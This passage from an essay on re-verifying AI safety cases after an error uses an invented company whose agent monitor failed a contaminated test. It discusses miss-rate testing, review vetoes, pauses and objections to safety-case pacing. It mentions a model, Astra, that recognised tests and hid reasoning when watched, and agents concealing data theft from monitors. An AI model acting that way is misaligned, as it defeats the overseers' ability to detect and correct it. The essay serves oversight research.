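A sample of 100 transcripts with four misses would give the same estimate of 4%, but the upper bound would be 8.9%, or 89 missed acts per million. A monitor that really missed 6% of harmful acts would miss four or fewer in about 28% of such tests. With 500 transcripts, it would miss 20 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

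The company also has a reason to want a large sample. Even a monitor with a true miss rate of 4% will fail the test of 500 transcripts about 35% of the time. With 1,000 transcripts and at most 47 misses allowed, it would fail about 12% of the time. Writing another 500 transcripts may cost less than extending the pause by a month.

Repeated tests make a bad monitor more likely to pass. One that misses exactly 6% has about a 5% chance of passing each test of 500. If the company made five attempts and the repairs between them changed nothing, the monitor would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once. The agreement should therefore limit the number of attempts or make the standard stricter each time, and every attempt needs new transcripts.

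### What the test leaves open

The figure of 58 still depends on claim B, that the agent attempts a harmful act in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks. The reviewer finds from the file records that the trial tasks were never in the agent's training data. Staff had also read every trial transcript themselves. Claim B therefore stands, but the margin is small. At the upper bound, the agent would exceed the limit if it attempted more than about 1,040 harmful acts per million tasks, and claim B allows up to 1,000.

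The test also measures an average over the kinds of harm the reviewer thought of. Suppose 50 of her 500 transcripts show the agent hiding data theft among ordinary file transfers, and the monitor misses 12 of those but only 8 of the other 450. Its miss rate is then 24% for data theft and 1.8% for everything else. Data theft made up 10% of the test, but no one knows its share of the agent's real attempts. If that share is more than about 19%, the overall miss rate will exceed 6%.

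An agent that has learned to hide its intentions may write transcripts unlike any the reviewer can invent. The result doesn't cover later versions of the agent, or hazards outside the argument, such as security holes the agent may introduce by mistake.

### Findings, decision and return to use

The reviewer sends her draft to the company, which may correct factual errors but not change her conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. She publishes her findings before the board meets. All five conditions are met. A second reviewer agrees but dissents on one point, arguing that the agent should not work with customer data until the company has tested the monitor on many more examples of hidden data theft.

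The board accepts the dissent. It replaces the old claim C with a claim that the monitor catches at least 94% of harmful acts, and approves the top-level claim only for work without customer data. The safety case now covers less than it did before the error, which is reasonable because it allows a quicker restart.

For the first 10,000 tasks, staff read every alarm on the day it occurs. If claim B is right, they should see about 10 harmful attempts at most. A true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so the company agrees in advance to pause again if it confirms 20. Reading alarms can't reveal the attempts the monitor misses, so staff also plant known harmful transcripts among the real ones and read a random sample of those the monitor has passed.

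OpenAI did something similar in August. Help Net Security reports that the company ran smaller training runs and evaluations before its largest planned run, to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI also prioritized moving safety and alignment research into its more secure environments. That priority makes sense after an error, because the repair may require some of this research.

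The last step is to decide what would trigger another pause. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically if any of those assumptions fails. In the invented case, the approval would lapse if the company changed the agent or the monitor, connected the agent to the internet, or found more test material in the training data. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers also ask how long a case is valid and why, so the approval should have an expiry date.

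Some triggers can take effect without a meeting. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, according to IT之家. The guidelines also call for an easy way to find everything a developer has used a misaligned model for, such as writing training data or scoring other models. After a second error, a record of those uses would save the reviewer much of the work of finding how far the error extends.

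### Advice or a veto

A developer can ignore an advisory finding. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Astra recognised about half of its tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers had not found Astra unsafe, but the developer has the burden of proof in a safety case, so a finding of "we can't tell" should count against a release.

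A full veto has its own problems. The reviewer would have to decide how much risk society should accept, and expertise in testing monitors does not qualify her to do that. The developer would also have more reason to choose a lenient reviewer, since her approval would matter more.

A narrower veto would avoid much of this. The reviewer would decide only whether the developer had met the written conditions, and the developer could not restart until she agreed that it had. She could refuse to confirm that the monitor passed, but not insist on a limit of 20 missed acts instead of 60. The board, or a regulator if there is one, would decide whether meeting the conditions was enough. Because the reviewer's veto would depend on the conditions, she should publish any objection to them before testing begins.

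### One reviewer or several

A second reviewer is most useful if she works differently from the first, because two reviewers who rely on the same incomplete list of files will probably overlook the same fault. If a test was contaminated, one team could do most of the work while another writes some of the transcripts. If the whole case is in doubt, two separate reviews are worth the extra cost, provided enough qualified people are available.

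Reviewers may then disagree, as METR's staff did about Anthropic. If they disagree about whether the developer has met a condition, the pause should continue while a third reviewer runs whatever test would settle the question. If they agree on the facts but not on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the board should decide and respond to the dissent in writing. The developer should not be allowed to settle disagreements by majority vote, because it could add friendly reviewers until they outnumbered the others.

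A third party needs to resolve disputes about whether a reviewer did her job properly. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would have government-approved standards and could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. No such body exists for AI yet.

### Deadlines and limited use during the pause

The reviewer should have a deadline, because a review without one could keep a safe model out of use indefinitely. But the model should not return to use automatically when the deadline passes, since the developer would then gain by handing over records late. Each day that the developer is late with records should extend the deadline by a day, and a reviewer who hasn't finished by the deadline should have to publish what she has checked and how much longer she needs.

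Developers find it hard to keep to long waiting periods they set themselves. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei had recommended, according to UNN. He says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

Limited use can make a pause less disruptive, provided that it doesn't depend on the suspended claim. Suppose the invented company lets its agent continue with a tenth of the usual tasks. This cuts the total number of missed acts by 90%, but the rate is still about 80 per million tasks, above the limit of 60. The company could instead have a person approve each of the agent's changes. To meet the limit, these reviewers would have to catch a quarter of the harmful acts that the monitor misses. If the monitor's true rate is at the top of the earlier interval, 102 missed acts per million tasks, they would have to catch about 41%.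 Someone would need to test whether they can, because tired reviewers who trust the agent may catch very few.

Stopping all use of the model is safer while the developer doesn't know what the error affects. Once the developer has traced the error, it can consider limited use for each kind of work separately, as OpenAI did with the jobs in its research clusters.

### How long it would take and how many people

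The reviews from earlier in 2026 give a rough basis for estimating how long re-verification would take. In the invented case, writing and checking 500 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours, or four person-weeks. Tracing the shared folder might take another two person-weeks, running and scoring the tests might take one, and checking the argument and writing the findings might take two. Four people could finish these nine person-weeks of work in about three weeks, allowing for some waiting. METR and Redwood's inspection of OpenAI's monitors took six person-weeks over the same length of time.

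Re-checking a whole case would take longer. The review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months, and METR's November review of Anthropic took more than six. In theory, six people working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks, but they would have to wait for records and discuss each other's findings, so two to three months is more realistic.

Even the three-week review would have outlasted OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. The developer can shorten the review by having an outside reviewer keep a store of unused transcripts, which would save up to four person-weeks in the invented case. Hiring more people to check would also shorten it. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that 80% of his company works on verification and 10–20% on design, and that AI companies have roughly the reverse, though his figure for AI companies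 is an outsider's impression. He also welcomed outside auditors, but Zinner points out that this leaves open whether they would see the evidence before the company decided to restart.

### Westover's objections

Some researchers think the whole approach gives safety cases too much weight. Alek Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026) criticises a policy under which a company, before deploying a model, must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has answered them. Westover supports risk assessment but objects to using this policy to set the pace of AI progress.

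#### Blocking deployments misses other dangers

Westover argues that even a perfect test for direct harm from a deployment would not be enough, because a company can create danger without deploying anything. For example, thieves could steal its research methods and use them to build a harmful model. The policy may also stop development too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Other companies and countries would have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now shows that it is serious.

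One reply to Westover is that a safety case can cover more than deployment. OpenAI's September guidelines apply to training runs, and a developer could be required to show that its models are secure against theft before continuing. Work could then be halted earlier. This reply is only partial, because each case would still cover one system or run, not the combined effect of the whole industry's research.

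This objection has less force against re-verification. A reviewer who checks a repaired monitor is not trying to set the pace of AI progress, and her work is compatible with a general slowdown. But a company might present her approval as evidence that its other activities are safe too, so her findings should name the activities they cover.

#### Nobody knows how to make a convincing case

According to Westover, nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe if it is capable enough to be dangerous. Approval would therefore depend on judgements not based on clear principles. The review of DeepMind's case supports this view, since it found serious gaps even in an argument about a model that was supposedly unable to cause severe harm.

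If the burden of proof were strictly on the developer, this ignorance would keep dangerous models paused rather than let them through, because no developer could make the required case. Westover answers that the rule would not survive the pressure to continue, so this reply works only as well as the rule is protected from that pressure.

In re-verification, Westover's objection matters more for some errors than for others. People know how to check whether a monitor catches 94% of a set of harmful transcripts, but it is much harder to tell whether those transcripts resemble a scheming model's real behaviour. If the error is a contaminated test, a reviewer can restore the evidence to what everyone thought it was before, though the repaired case will still be weak if the original was. If the error is in the main inference, the objection applies in full, and a restart approval is worth little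 more than the first approval.

#### Commercial pressure would turn approval into a formality

Westover expects that if standards are vague and the pressure to continue is strong, auditors would approve dangerous models, giving companies a "stamp of approval" to carry on. There is some evidence for this. Rodriguez says that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk reports, but doesn't know how to write a reporting requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He thinks Anthropic has already shown that a company can write one document to satisfy the law and keep another for its real decisions.

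Developers sometimes hold back a model despite commercial pressure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, and Anthropic delayed its next model without an incident prompting it. But both companies made these decisions voluntarily, so the examples don't show that an auditor could resist the same pressure.

Shared rules could reduce the pressure. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said its pause in training had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. OpenAI argued that common standards would let cautious companies continue without falling behind careless ones. That could work if someone enforced the standards, but OpenAI's proposal doesn't say whether anyone would.

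This objection applies to re-verification at least as strongly as to a first review. The company has already built its plans around the model, and customers may be waiting for it to return. Numerical conditions help because a manager can't argue 24 misses down to 21. But she can still push for weak conditions when they are set, so setting them early only shifts the pressure to that stage.

#### Favouritism, long pauses and the alternatives

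Westover has two smaller objections. Because safety cases are complicated, regulators or auditors could favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. And pauses could last so long that they delay the benefits of AI or let an adversary build powerful AI first. Publishing the conditions and findings would make favouritism easier to notice. Westover thinks the United States leads China by several months, so a three-week re-check of one model would use up only a small part of that lead, though frequent reviews of whole cases would use up more.

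As a stopgap, he would prefer simple legal limits on how companies use AI to develop AI. A company might have to wait six months before using a new model for this research, or spend on it no more than 10% of its computing budget from the end of 2026. An inspector can check a model's age much more easily than judge a safety case. But such limits would not replace re-verification. The invented company's monitor had been faulty since March, and a six-month wait would not have revealed that 400 transcripts were in the wrong folder.

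Westover also warns that blocking models on the basis of safety cases discourages companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave, such as cybersecurity exercises, and from releasing models to the public. People would then know less about what the most capable models can do. This applies to re-verification because a developer can't find an error in a test it never runs.

### Would developers hide their errors?

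A developer that must pause and undergo a review whenever it reports an error has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the invented company expects the pause to cost $20 million and thinks there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover the error if it says nothing. On financial grounds alone, it will disclose the error only if the penalty for concealment exceeds $200 million (20 / 0.1). If the review took half as long and cost $10 million, and the chance of discovery were 40%, any penalty above $25 million would be enough (10 / 0.4).

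OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily disclosed embarrassing errors, including accidentally grading chains of thought. But neither company's disclosure led to a mandatory outside review, so these cases don't show how the companies would behave if disclosing an error triggered one.

Shorter reviews and a better chance of finding errors would both help. Embedded evaluators could examine a few randomly chosen tests each month, whether or not anyone had reported a problem. Employees who find an error also need a safe way to report it to someone outside the team that made it. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established practices and nobody escapes liability for real harm. A similar rule could reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly reports its own error, while still requiring the full review.

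According to IT之家, OpenAI's September guidelines would hold senior managers accountable, including in their performance reviews, for a training run's safety case and for the response to any incident. If the company counted incidents against managers, they would have a reason to find fewer. It would be better to judge them on how quickly they report a problem and how completely they trace it.

The length of a review should also depend on what the error affects, not on who found it, so that reporting a typing error barely delays the company's restart. But if the invented company had known about the contaminated test and hidden it, the reviewer would have to re-check the whole case, which could take months instead of three weeks.
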